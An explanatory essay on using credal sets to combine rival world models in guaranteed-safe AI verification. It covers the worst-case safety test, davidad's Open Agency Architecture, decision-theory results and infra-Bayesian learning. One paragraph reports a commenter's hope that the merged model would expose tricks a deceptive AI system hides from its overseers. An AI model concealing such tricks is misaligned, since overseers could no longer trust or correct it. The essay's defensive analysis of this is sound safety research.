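# Imprecise probability as a way to combine rival hypotheses in one AI world model

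## Credal sets and the worst-case safety test

Imprecise probability describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, where standard probability theory uses a single one. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers developed it for problems in which the evidence is too thin or conflicting to justify exact numbers. Some AI safety researchers would let an AI system act only once someone has shown that its behaviour is safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. People disagree about how the world works, so these researchers want to use imprecise probability to combine the rival accounts in one model and require safety under all of them. One worry is that a party that distrusts the others might deliberately wreck the model by using its right to add accounts. Another is that requiring safety under every account might leave the system nothing useful to do.

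### Guaranteed-safe AI

The setting comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals that pair an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system took a given action or followed a given policy, which is a rule that fixes what the system does after every possible history. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, often by setting a ceiling on the probability of harm. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether a policy meets the specification relative to the world model. The system that proposes the policy can be an uninterpretable neural network, as long as its output is used only after passing the verifier's check.

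One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and the verification step determines whether each sequence's risk of harmful application stays below a conservative bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a failure. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A million safe miles by a self-driving car are evidence of a low failure rate only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the trial, and they may well drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so that regulators and members of the public can challenge them.

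The guarantee is only as good as the model, and the world may be too complex for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If it is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. This accounts for the model's errors, but the bound falls quickly, to about 37% after a thousand steps when δ is 0.1%. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably could exist only in a world that permits accurate models. This shows at most that some machine could hold such a model, not that people could read and audit it. Their third reply, which is harder to dispute, is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model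 merely makes them explicit.

The framework introduces sets to handle human behaviour, which is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person. Each behaviour may itself involve chance. The verifier must validate the specification for every combination of these behaviours, but nobody has to state how likely each one is.

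Their formal definition generalises this. For each state of the world and each action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A model that returns one exact distribution is a special case. The definition also allows a probability distribution over several world models, so the framework does not settle whether rival accounts should be kept as an unweighted set or given weights.

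### Credal sets

An example from Daniel Ellsberg (1961) shows why someone might use a set of probability distributions instead of just one. An urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution supports both choices for someone who maximises expected value, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices make sense for someone who dislikes unknown odds and whose set includes every distribution that gives red a probability of one third and blue anything between zero and two thirds. Experimenters have found this pattern many times, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites some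 recent experiments that suggest it is rarer than most people assumed.

Decision theorists call a bet risky if its odds are known and ambiguous if they are unknown. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and means uncertainty to which nobody assigns probabilities. If a coin has come up heads in half of several hundred tosses, there is good evidence for giving heads a probability of one half. There is no such evidence for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has ever tossed, and using a range from 0 to 1 for that coin distinguishes ambiguity from a probability of one half.

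A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, which people use when the evidence doesn't justify any single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that the event doesn't happen. These two numbers leave out some of the information in the set. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3, but these ranges don't show that every member who gives blue a higher probability gives yellow a correspondingly lower one.

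"Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so some member attains the highest probability of harm, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members. If P and Q belong to it, so does λP + (1 − λ)Q for any weight λ between 0 and 1.

The convexity requirement needs a defence because the union of two parties' convex sets is usually not convex, so mixtures of their distributions have to be added. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who did most to establish credal sets, called these mixtures "potential resolutions of the conflict" between rival distributions and held that a person in suspense between the rivals should not exclude them in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, where the phrase appears, criticises Levi for never explaining clearly why weighted averages, and only those, should count as resolutions.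 Mixing can also remove an independence that both parties accept. Suppose one party gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, the other gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. The probability that both events occur is then 1/9 for the first party and 4/9 for the second. The equal mixture gives each event 1/2 but gives the pair 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires.

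*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives a more practical argument for convexity. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues consider a regulator who sees only the outputs of AI services and wants to deter every provider that breaks a rule while keeping every provider that obeys it. They prove that a scheme can do this exactly when the rule-breaking distributions form a credal set. Without convexity, a provider with two non-compliant models could randomise between them and produce a mixture that counts as compliant. Adding these mixtures to the non-compliant set prevents this, but some providers that obey the rule are then classed as breaking it.

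Doubts about exact probabilities are much older. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, and the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be specified only to within an interval. Levi went further and treated the set of probabilities as the belief itself, first in *On indeterminate probabilities* (Levi, 1974) and most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He argued that a person may decline to name a number because they clearly judge that the evidence does not warrant one, not because they are confused or introspect poorly. He thought the same sets could represent groups whose members disagree, so his work is the closest precursor to the proposal to merge rival world models. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) unified scattered results into a general statistical theory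 and did much to popularize the term "imprecise probability".

### The worst-case test

Call one candidate account of how the world works a hypothesis. In the simplest case it is a single probability distribution over outcomes for each policy. A merged model is a world model that contains the hypotheses of several parties at once. Write H for the set of hypotheses in the model, π for a policy, and P_h(harm | π) for the probability of harm under hypothesis h if the system follows π. The worst-case test with ceiling ε is the condition

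max over all h in H of P_h(harm | π) ≤ ε.

Equivalently, the upper probability of harm must not exceed ε. The safe set contains every policy that passes for a given model and ceiling.

Adding a hypothesis can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. The safe set of a merged model consists of the policies that every party would have passed on its own. Including the disputed mixtures does not change this set. If a policy has harm probability a under one hypothesis and b under another, any mixture of the two gives a probability between a and b, so it cannot exceed the larger. A verifier with a finite list of hypotheses can therefore check each one and ignore the infinitely many mixtures. The problem that Singh and colleagues found with adding mixtures does not arise here, because the probability of harm is linear in the mixing weights. It would return for a specification without that property,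 such as a requirement that two safeguards fail independently.

The test's result can depend on whether the parties disagree about whole histories or about single steps. Suppose a policy has two steps. One hypothesis assigns a 0.9% probability of danger to the first step and none to the second, and the other hypothesis does the reverse. The policy passes a 1% ceiling under either hypothesis. But if the model stores a separate set for each step and the worst case can use a different member at each, both steps carry a 0.9% danger and the total is about 1.8%. The policy then fails because of a combination that neither party believes. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues attaches its sets to single states and actions, so anyone who builds on it has to decide whether to permit such combinations.

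### Two parties and three policies

In an invented example, parties A and B must jointly approve a policy for an AI system. They have agreed that the probability of harm must not exceed 1%, and they can choose a fast policy, a slow policy, or doing nothing.

| Policy | Harm under A | Harm under B | Equal-weight average | Highest | Worst-case test at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.85% | 1.5% | Fails |
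| Slow | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.45% | 0.8% | Passes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

A alone would approve all three policies. The merged model's safe set contains only two, slow and do nothing, because B's hypothesis rules out the fast policy. If the parties had used pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one distribution, the fast policy would have passed with equal weights. It would have passed under any average that gave A at least 38.5% of the weight, so the parties would have spent much of the argument on the weights.

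Evidence can also change the average harm without changing the worst case. Suppose new data are ten times as probable under A as under B and leave each party's own estimate of harm unchanged. Equal weights become 10/11 for A and 1/11 for B, and the average harm from the fast policy falls to about 0.32%. The worst case stays at 1.5%, because the usual way to update a credal set is to update each member separately and discard only those that gave the evidence a probability of zero, so B's hypothesis remains in the set. The general problem is known as belief inertia. Someone who starts with every possible weighting of two hypotheses, from 0 to 1, still has every weighting after any amount of inconclusive evidence. Walley accepted this as the proper consequence of claiming total ignorance, but pointed out that evidence does change a slightly narrower range. If A's weight starts anywhere between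 1% and 99%, the same data move it to between about 9% and 99.9%. A merged model that guarantees B a place whatever the evidence can't adjust in this way unless it also has an admission rule, which decides which hypotheses enter and which drop out.

### A ceiling is not a choice rule

The worst-case test only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it does not choose between "slow" and "do nothing". Maximin chooses the policy whose expected value is highest under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy. The two procedures are easy to confuse because both use the worst case, but maximin can choose a policy that fails the test or reject one that passes it.

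For example, suppose the fast policy brings a benefit of 10 units, the slow policy 6 and doing nothing 0, whether or not harm occurs. If harm occurs, we subtract a fixed penalty. B's hypothesis is the less favourable one for both active policies. Their worst-case expected values depend on the size of the penalty.

| Cost of harm | Fast | Slow | Do nothing | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | Fast |
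| 700 units | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Slow |
| 1,000 units | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0 | Do nothing |

If the harm counts as a loss of 500, maximin selects the fast policy, which exceeds the 1% ceiling. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, maximin selects inaction, even though the slow policy is within the ceiling. Applying the ceiling doesn't require putting a number on that loss, only agreeing on a probability. It therefore suits parties who agree that an outcome is unacceptable but would never agree on how large a loss to assign it. Its drawback is that it doesn't account for benefits, so a policy with a 1.01% probability of harm fails however much good it would do.

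A credal set does not commit anyone to maximin either. In a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decision-making, Bradley discusses several other rules, including Levi's E-admissibility and a more permissive rule that Walley favoured. E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Adding mixtures of A and B to the set can therefore change which options are permitted, although it did not change the ceiling. With harm at 1,000 units, the fast policy is best under A and doing nothing is best under B. The slow policy is best under neither, but it is best under mixtures that give A between about 29% and 50% of the weight, so a convex set permits it as well.

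A rule that permits all three options gives the parties little guidance, and critics of imprecise probability have complained that this leads to paralysis. Defenders answer that some options really are incomparable on the evidence, and that any theory that always ranked them would give rankings the evidence doesn't support. The complaint is weaker against a safety test, which only has to produce a list of acceptable policies. Parties A and B can then choose between slow and do nothing by any procedure they like, including a vote.

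### The positions in dispute

Some people would admit every party's hypotheses, because people who cannot agree on a single forecast can still agree on a policy that is safe under all their forecasts. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, describes a plan in this spirit. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, each hypothesis may be a set of distributions. Its supporters argue that sets are needed even without disagreement, because an agent cannot handle any hypothesis that describes the whole world. Advocates of weighting want the evidence to determine how much each hypothesis counts, so that a badly supported one cannot block a policy just by being included. Sceptics doubt that worst-case reasoning over sets adds much to what a careful user of ordinary probabilities can already do.

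## The case for admitting every party's hypotheses

Parties who put all their hypotheses into one world model need to agree on a definition of harm and a ceiling, but they don't have to agree on whose estimate is better or how much weight each one deserves.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The Open Agency Architecture, a draft that David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) posted in 2022, shows how people might build such a model. Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since called the draft largely outdated and points readers to the thesis of a programme he ran at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The draft is still useful here because it describes, step by step, what would happen to the beliefs and preferences of several stakeholders.

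AI services that davidad calls modellers would write formal descriptions of the world, using scientific data and human ideas, and people would check them much as programmers review code. A version-control system, like those used for software, would record each edit, which stakeholders had reviewed it, and where some stakeholders defer to others or "agree to disagree". Other AI services, called elicitors, would help people express their preferences in the model's formal language, and a separate version-control system would track those preferences. A learning algorithm would then train inside the model to find policies that do well under various weightings of the preferences.

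The world model uses credal sets, so in davidad's words it "is really a large class of world models", and the algorithm would practise against that class rather than a single forecast. A simulator would give the algorithm pessimised rollouts, which are simulated runs chosen to show how the current policy could go wrong. The search method, branch-and-bound, divides the possibilities into regions, calculates a limit on how bad each region could be, and discards any region that cannot contain the worst case. AI heuristics can suggest where to look first, and a bad suggestion slows the search but doesn't make the resulting bound wrong.

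A bargaining solver would next calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and choose a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Finally, the stakeholders would read reports on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

| Step | Beliefs or preferences | What happens to disagreement |
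|---|---|---|
| Modellers and model version control | Beliefs | The system records it and lets it stand |
| Elicitors and preference version control | Preferences | The system records what people want |
| Pessimised rollouts | Beliefs | The policy has to cope with unfavourable possibilities |
| Bargaining solver | Preferences | Stakeholders' gains are traded off |
| Final review | Both | Stakeholders decide together, perhaps by vote |

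The plan therefore has stakeholders bargain over preferences but not beliefs. This is reasonable because someone can accept a less preferred outcome in return for a concession elsewhere, but a concession doesn't make a bridge they expect to collapse any safer. The separation is incomplete, since the bargaining solver needs beliefs to work out what a policy is worth to each stakeholder. Davidad does not specify whether the solver would use the shared model or each stakeholder's own beliefs.

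In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie expect the AI's world model to resemble a collection of models because many sciences have competing theories. Nobody would have to assign a probability to each theory, which would remove a subjective step from the modelling. Kolly and Segerie add that the collection must be large enough for reality to lie close to one of its members.

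### What each party gains from the union

A merged model passes only the policies that every party would have passed on its own, because a policy has to stay within the ceiling under all of their hypotheses. Let H_A and H_B be the sets of hypotheses that parties A and B hold, and let S(H) be the safe set for a model containing the set H. Then

S(H_A ∪ H_B) = S(H_A) ∩ S(H_B).

The same reasoning works for any number of parties, provided every hypothesis makes predictions about the same policies in a common vocabulary and everyone uses the same specification and ceiling. The hypotheses need not be true, sensible or sincere.

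This matters most when one party is eager to see a policy approved. Suppose a policy has a 1.9% probability of harm under A's hypothesis, and B submits a hypothesis under which it is perfectly safe. The equal-weight average is 0.95%, so a system that averaged the hypotheses would approve the policy under a 1% limit. In the merged model, the highest probability is still 1.9% and the policy fails, however many optimistic hypotheses B adds. Because adding a hypothesis can never get a policy approved, A can be sure that every approved policy is safe by A's own standards without trusting B's beliefs or honesty. B could still block every policy, which would make the system less useful but would not weaken A's safety guarantee.

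Duplicates also don't affect the union. If B splits into two organisations that both submit the zero-risk hypothesis, an equal-weight average over the three submissions falls to about 0.63%. The merged model stays the same, because adding a hypothesis that a set already contains doesn't change the set. Parties to a pooling scheme have to decide who counts as a separate party and how many votes each one gets, while for the safety test, parties to a union only have to decide who may contribute.

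Admitting every party's hypotheses also helps people who belong to no party and only want the guarantee to be true. If any admitted hypothesis is correct, an approved policy's probability of harm is at most ε, and nobody needs to know which hypothesis is correct. If none is exactly right but one gives every event a probability within η of the true one, the probability of harm is at most ε + η. With a ceiling of 1% and an error of half a percentage point, that bound is 1.5%. Adding hypotheses can reduce the smallest error in the set but never increase it.

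A commenter on davidad's post gave a version of this argument for deceptive AI systems. The commenter hoped that some model in the convex set would reveal any trick a hostile system tried to hide from its overseers, and that the policy would then fail. The set has to be broad enough to expose the trick but narrow enough to let some useful policies pass. The commenter thought a small worked example should exist if the idea is sound, and said that davidad agreed and planned to produce one.

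Each party could get the same protection by running its own verifier and holding a veto, since that also approves only the policies that every party accepts. The merged model's advantage is that it helps the planner find such a policy. A planner trained on only one party's hypotheses may produce policy after policy that another party rejects. Training it on pessimised rollouts from the whole set accounts for those objections while the policy is still being designed. The parties can also inspect and extend the model without changing the AI system that does the planning. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper with Dalrymple, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that it is best to think of the world model as separate from the AI system.

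### Tests for which mixtures matter

The intersection property holds for any test that checks hypotheses one at a time. Adding mixtures to make the set convex is a separate step, and whether it changes the result depends on the specification. Mixtures make no difference to a ceiling on the probability of harm or on the expected value of a fixed quantity, such as the number of deaths, because both are linear in the mixing weights.

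A cap on variance behaves differently. Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir and the specification caps the variance of the water level, measured in metres, at 2. Under a proposed policy, A expects an average level of 10 metres and B expects 14, and both expect a variance of 1. The policy passes under each hypothesis. The variance of a mixture, however, is

λσ_A² + (1 − λ)σ_B² + λ(1 − λ)(μ_A − μ_B)²,

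where λ is the weight on A, μ is the average level and σ² the variance under each hypothesis. With equal weights this comes to 1 + 4 = 5, so the policy fails once the set includes the mixture.

The additional 4 comes entirely from the parties' disagreement about the average. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to keep the water steady at whatever level it reaches, both parties think the policy achieves this, so rejecting it is a mistake. If a town downstream needs to know the level in advance, the disagreement matters because it makes the level harder to predict. Capping the expected squared distance from a fixed target instead can avoid the problem. With a target of 12 metres, that expected squared distance is 5 under A, B and every mixture of them.

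Specifications that contain "or" can cause the same trouble. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on the mathematics of such models, seeks a language for proofs about linear inequalities between probabilities, joined by "and" or "or". Mixtures cause no trouble when "and" joins the inequalities. But suppose a rule requires at least one of two power lines to have a failure probability of 1% or less. A gives the first line 0% and the second 4%, while B gives the reverse. Each party thinks the rule is satisfied, but an equal mixture gives both lines 2% and breaks it. The parties can still merge their models under such a rule, as long as the verifier checks only the hypotheses they submitted.

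### From stakeholders to adversaries

The intersection property makes the union look suited to parties who distrust each other, such as rival companies or governments. Davidad doesn't claim this in his post, where he describes stakeholders who review one another's edits and sometimes defer to one another. ARIA comes close to the idea in two calls for proposals. In the one on mathematics, it defines a correct system as one whose probability of causing harm stays within society's limit "for all models in the class". In its *Safeguarded AI* call of October 2024, it asks for ways to bargain over irreconcilable differences, but the differences it lists are in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. The idea that hostile parties could each insert their own beliefs is therefore an inference from the design. The inference is sound for the safety guarantee, because the derivation above doesn't depend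 on anyone's motives.

Parties that distrust each other would still have to agree to use the shared test. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination in which every actor with enough computing power to be dangerous would follow his method or an equivalent one. He still thought the method was technically feasible, but he no longer thought the coordination was politically feasible, because governments and companies see more advantage in racing. He still expects formal world models to be useful for narrower systems, such as supply chains and power grids, where the parties already have reasons to work together.

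Some hypotheses can still count for more than others under davidad's approach. In a later comment, he wrote that he favours minimax weighted expected regret, a decision rule he attributes to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The regret of an option under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best option under that distribution. The rule multiplies each regret by a weight attached to the distribution and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Parties who used the rule would have to argue about weights again, but only when choosing among policies that had already passed the safety test.

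### Consensus as suspended judgement

Levi gave a philosophical reason for representing a disagreement with a set of probability distributions. *Consensus as Shared Agreement and Outcome of Inquiry* (1985) distinguishes the agreement people may reach at the end of an inquiry from the common ground they need at the beginning. If two people assign different probabilities and want to investigate together, starting from either person's probabilities would assume that the other is wrong. Levi argued that both should instead suspend judgement between their views. They then share a credal set that contains both distributions and their mixtures, although neither has persuaded the other.

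Unlike suspending judgement, averaging adds a new opinion, as definite as the estimates it combines. Averaging A's and B's estimates for the fast policy gives 0.85%, which may be a good guess, but neither party held it and no new evidence supports it.

Levi's account assumes that both parties are willing to have their views investigated. A party that is certain of its hypothesis and wants only to protect itself may accept the worst-case test, but it has not suspended judgement in Levi's sense. The consensus Levi describes is also a starting point, which inquiry is supposed to narrow. It gives a reason to include B's hypothesis at the outset, but much less reason to keep it once there is strong evidence against it.

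### Why two Bayesians can rarely compromise

Another argument for sets comes from *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish. They consider two people, Dick and Jane, who each maximise expected utility using a single probability distribution. Dick and Jane agree that one outcome is better than another, but they disagree about the probability of an event and about the utility of a third outcome. The utility each assigns to an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world.

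A compromise must maximise expected utility with one distribution and one utility function of the same kind, and it must rank one option above another whenever both Dick and Jane do. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that only Dick's own preferences and Jane's own preferences meet both conditions.

A short calculation shows why. Give the outcome they agree is worse a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, respecting unanimous preferences forces the compromise to value every option at a weighted average of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities. Let w be Dick's weight. For bets that pay only the 0 and 1 outcomes, this means that the compromise's probability for an event is p = wp_D + (1 − w)p_J, where p_D and p_J are Dick's and Jane's probabilities. For outcomes that are certain, it means that the compromise's utility for the third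 outcome is u = wu_D + (1 − w)u_J. Now consider an option that yields the third outcome if the event occurs and the worst outcome if it doesn't. An expected-utility maximiser must value it at pu, but the weighted average of Dick's and Jane's values differs from pu by

w(1 − w)(p_D − p_J)(u_D − u_J).

This is zero only if one person has all the weight, or they agree about the probability, or they agree about the utility.

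For example, suppose a project succeeds only if a certain event occurs. Dick gives the event a probability of 20% and success a utility of 0.9, so the project is worth 0.18 to him. Jane gives the event 80% and success only 0.1, so it is worth 0.08 to her. Both would rather have a 20% chance of an outcome they both value at 1, which is worth 0.20. But someone who averages their probabilities and their utilities gets 50% and 0.5, values the project at 0.25, and chooses it over the option they both prefer.

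Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane later allowed the value of an outcome to depend on the state of the world. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) they found that a compromise can then exist, but only under very restrictive conditions.

A set avoids the problem if it keeps Dick's probabilities with Dick's utilities and Jane's with Jane's, and ranks one option above another only when both of them do. This preserves every unanimous preference but leaves many pairs of options unranked. Levi's convex sets do not automatically preserve unanimous preferences. If the consensus includes mixtures of the probabilities and, separately, mixtures of the utilities, it includes a probability of 50% paired with a utility of 0.5, and under that pair the project beats the option that Dick and Jane both prefer.

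Levi took up this conflict in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (2012), a reply to the 1989 paper. The dispute is about whether a consensus must preserve every comparison on which the parties agree. This example gives a good reason to doubt that it must. Dick dislikes the project because he thinks it will fail, and Jane dislikes it because she cares little about success. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because Dick's and Jane's reasons for the same preference contradict each other.

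The 1989 theorem gives limited support to merged safety models because it applies only to people who disagree about both probabilities and values. Parties to a safety test have already agreed on what counts as harm, and the test compares policies only by the probability of that harm, so u_D equals u_J in the formula above and the difference disappears. A weighted average of the parties' probabilities is then a coherent compromise, and if every party thinks one policy is safer than another, that policy also has the lower average probability of harm. The theorem does apply to davidad's bargaining solver, because there the stakeholders value outcomes differently and may also hold different beliefs. For the safety test itself, the argument against averaging has to be the one about protection, that a policy can pass on the average even though one party considers it too dangerous.

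### Robust social decisions

In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), the economists Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon give each person a set of probability distributions. A person definitely prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in their set. Society's preferences take the same form, with its own set of distributions and utility function. They ask which distributions society's set may contain if society must respect the definite preferences everyone shares.

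If society must respect all of them, and people's tastes are diverse enough, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs. Its set of distributions must then lie inside the intersection, rather than the union, of the sets held by everyone whose utility counts. Suppose A's distributions put the probability that a policy causes harm between 0.1% and 1.0%, and B's put it between 0.8% and 1.5%. Society may use only values from 0.8% to 1.0%, so the policy passes a 1% ceiling even though B thinks 1.5% is possible. If the two ranges did not overlap, society could not satisfy the principle without giving someone zero weight.

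The principle is so demanding because it also covers spurious unanimity. Danan and colleagues therefore examine a weaker version, which applies only when everyone has the same tastes over the outcomes at stake. Under this version, society's set may lie anywhere inside the convex hull of the union, the smallest convex set that contains all the parties' distributions. In the example, the hull runs from 0.1% to 1.5%. The weaker version can always be satisfied. It also suits a safety test better, because the parties share a definition of harm.

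The weaker principle allows society to use the whole convex hull, but it also allows a single average or A's set alone. We can rule out these alternatives by also requiring that society call an option better only if every party does. Suppose society's set, which is closed and convex, left out one of B's distributions. If society must compare every conceivable option, it would then rank some pair of options in a way that B, because of the missing distribution, did not. Society's set must therefore contain every party's distributions, and since it must also lie inside the convex hull of their union, it must be the whole hull.

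That additional requirement gives every party a veto. Neither the impossibility theorem nor the principle of respecting unanimous preferences implies the requirement, so advocates of the union have to defend it directly. Their best defence is that approval lets an AI system impose a risk on everyone, including people who think the risk is too high. The veto protects those people without requiring anyone to decide whose beliefs are right. This defence is weaker when refusing approval is also dangerous, because one party's veto then exposes the others to a risk they think is too high.

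## The infra-Bayesian case: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

So far, the arguments for sets of distributions have started from disagreement between people. Vanessa Kosoy's argument for infra-Bayesianism applies even to a single learner. Any complete description of the world that the learner can handle is probably false, so she proposes that it use hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

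### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis in some class, and revises those probabilities as observations arrive. Each hypothesis is a complete account of how the world responds to the learner's actions. Brittany Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the standard guarantees require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true hypothesis is in the class and starts with a probability above zero. The learner's predictions then eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. Learning theorists call this setting realizable. In a non-realizable setting, the true hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so the guarantees no longer hold.

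Gelb illustrates the failure with a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely. After s heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates, the prediction settles near 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. But if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner never arrives at a good approximation. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, and the next run, which is twice as long, contains only the other outcome.

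Gelb thinks non-realizability is normal for any agent in the real world, because a learner cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and the world contains the learner and other agents at least as complex. Gelb quotes Kosoy as saying on the AXRP podcast that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis they consider has that property.

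A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the obstacle, and gave the example of a device that takes in graphs and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both quantities are hard to compute in general, but feeding the device a single fully connected graph shows which one it reports. Someone replied that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and the argument needs only this weaker claim.

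Non-realizability can also lead to bad actions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives the example of a learner whose hypotheses all treat observations as independent draws. One of its two actions is always worse than the other. The learner takes the worse action for as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, it takes the worse action for two turns on average, so its policy is close to optimal under that hypothesis. Much the same is true under every other hypothesis in the class. But if the observations always alternate, the learner takes the worse action forever. The example shows that good performance under every hypothesis in a class doesn't guarantee good performance outside it. It doesn't show that training would produce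 such a learner, and nobody would design one on purpose.

A broad enough prior can sometimes avoid the problem. The same post describes a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable sequences and favours simple ones. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, a learner with this prior becomes nearly certain of the even bits, even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could generate. Proving this was difficult, although a person would notice the pattern in the even bits within minutes. According to the post, it is an open question what happens when the even bits are 1 only most of the time. The Solomonoff prior also can't be run on any real machine.

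### Hypotheses with gaps

A credal set can express the same regularity directly, as the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences under which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 1. The set contains a distribution for every possible behaviour of the odd bits, including behaviour too complex for the learner to compute. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the true distribution, so it is true whenever the even bits are 1. A Bayesian hypothesis with the same regularity would also need probabilities for the odd bits, and these would almost certainly be wrong. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel (Diffractor) and Kosoy say they want a learner to behave well whenever the world has some simple property it can exploit, even if the world as a whole is not simple.

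A hypothesis that leaves more of the world unspecified gives a weaker guarantee. At the extreme, a hypothesis that allows every distribution is certain to be true but useless for choosing an action.

Gelb uses a betting game to show how a gap can protect an agent. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his bet has no influence on the answer, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But his intended answers to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question he will get wrong, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

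Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice of questions might depend on the answers. Every bet has a worst case in which she loses, so she declines. A Bayesian who suspected Omega of choosing questions to beat him would decline too, but Ingrid can decline without having thought of that particular trick.

### Laws, worst cases and learning

In infra-Bayesianism, the simplest kind of hypothesis is a crisp causal law. An environment gives the probability of each observation after every possible history, so an environment and a policy together produce one probability distribution over complete histories. A crisp causal law is built from a set of environments and assigns to each policy the credal set of distributions that the policy could produce in them, including mixtures. "Crisp" means that the law uses ordinary sets of distributions, without the additional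 numbers that updating requires.

Write Λ for a law, Λ(π) for the credal set it gives for policy π, and U for the total reward over a history. The value of the policy under the law is its worst case,

V(π, Λ) = min over all P in Λ(π) of E_P[U],

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. This is maximin, although people who count losses instead of rewards call it minimax. Infra-Bayesians often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and can do anything the law permits.

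*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a slot machine with two arms as an example. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every pull, for unknown reasons. The first arm guarantees an average payout of only 0.3 and the second guarantees 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second.

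Infra-regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best guarantee available under a law:

Reg(π, Λ) = max over all π′ of V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ).

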